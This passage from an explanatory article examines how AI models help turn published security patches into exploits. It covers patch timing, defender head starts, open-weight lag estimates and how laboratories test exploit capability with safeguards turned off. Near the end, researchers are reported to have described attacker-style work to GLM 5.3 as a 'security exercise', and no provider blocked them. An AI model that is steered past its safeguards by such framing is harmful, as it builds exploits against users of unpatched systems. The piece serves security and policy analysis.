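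Keeping a fix private until it ships would prevent attackers from studying it before the release. Vague wording is not enough, because GLM 5.3 identified Mozilla's disguised fixes. But secrecy is awkward for open-source projects, where volunteers normally discuss and test changes in public. It also protects only people who update quickly, because once the new version is out, an attacker can compare it with the old one, even if both are compiled.

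Ament and colleagues also advise against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could chain together. If the chat server had one flaw that revealed its memory layout and another that overwrote memory, publishing both fixes on the same day would give an attacker most of an exploit. If the fixes came out in separate weekly releases, many users would have installed the first before the second became public.

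This advice is hard to follow for some software. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is most worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. KIberblick also describes a case from August in which a scan came ten minutes after an OCaml maintainer proposed a security fix, which is too fast for even daily releases to keep up with.

Security teams can also use the exploit tests to decide which of hundreds of pending updates to install first. Microsoft's ratings were a poor guide to which Windows flaws Mythos Preview could trigger, so a team could have a model try to build a PoC on a test machine. A working PoC would be direct evidence that a flaw can be triggered. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that it can't, because an attacker may have a better model or more patience.

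### Who gains more

Xiao and colleagues make the strongest case that attackers benefit. They argue that frontier models have largely removed the shortage of people who can turn a patch into an exploit, and their tests on Firefox and Windows support this. Epoch AI's experiment extends the finding to a model anyone can download. Google considers it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using automated frameworks, because the frameworks are easy to set up and extend with new exploits.

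The argument that AI favours defenders depends partly on their getting strong models before attackers do. Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak give defenders early access to the companies' strongest models so that they can find and fix flaws first. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did half a year earlier. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. This lag gives defenders a real head start, but it has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

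Google says attackers' current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect, though it expects the tools to become stealthier. Defenders also have the source code, their own tests and the project's history, while an attacker may have only a compiled program.

When defenders get a head start in finding flaws, each patch they release can also help attackers work out how to exploit systems that haven't been updated. If early access lets a project repair 200 flaws in a month, people who update right away are much safer, but those who wait six months give attackers time to learn from 200 published patches. The same models can therefore help defend software that is updated quickly, such as a browser, and help attack devices that aren't, such as an old router.

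Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall. That seems right, since regression-style tests measure how well a model finds or exploits a flaw, but not how quickly people install updates. For N-days, the evidence suggests fairly clearly that attackers benefit more wherever updates are slow. In the long run, review before merging could help defenders by reducing the number of flaws, but nobody has yet shown that it does so across a large project.

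### How laboratories use the tests

When AI companies decide how to release a model, they want to know what it could do for an attacker if the safeguards failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore both run exploit tests with the safeguards off. These tests measure only what the model can do, so a separate test is needed to find out whether the safeguards work.

In Epoch AI's informal experiment, Ament and colleagues described their work to GLM 5.3 as a security exercise and otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. None of the model's providers, including Z.ai, blocked them. A provider's filter can protect only its own service, because an attacker can run an open-weight model without a filter.

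The companies no longer rely on benchmarks alone. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that sets out its safety tests, also covers FrontierCyber's real systems and attacks that experts carried out with the model on hardened targets. This makes sense now that Astra has saturated ExploitBench. Anthropic distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. That distinction is useful for deciding on access, because a model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them helps a maintainer more than an attacker.

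A company can give a model to selected defenders first, as in Glasswing and Daybreak, and open it to others later. This restriction stops being useful once an open-weight model has the same skill, because attackers can use that model instead. The lag estimates give a rough idea of how long that takes.

Such a restriction can be brief. In mid-August, Axios reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By the end of the month, anyone could download the model. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and had published its benchmark scores, so the company knew roughly how capable it was. Z.ai had reported no cyber results for the earlier GLM-5.2. CAISI ran its own tests on that model and found its abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.
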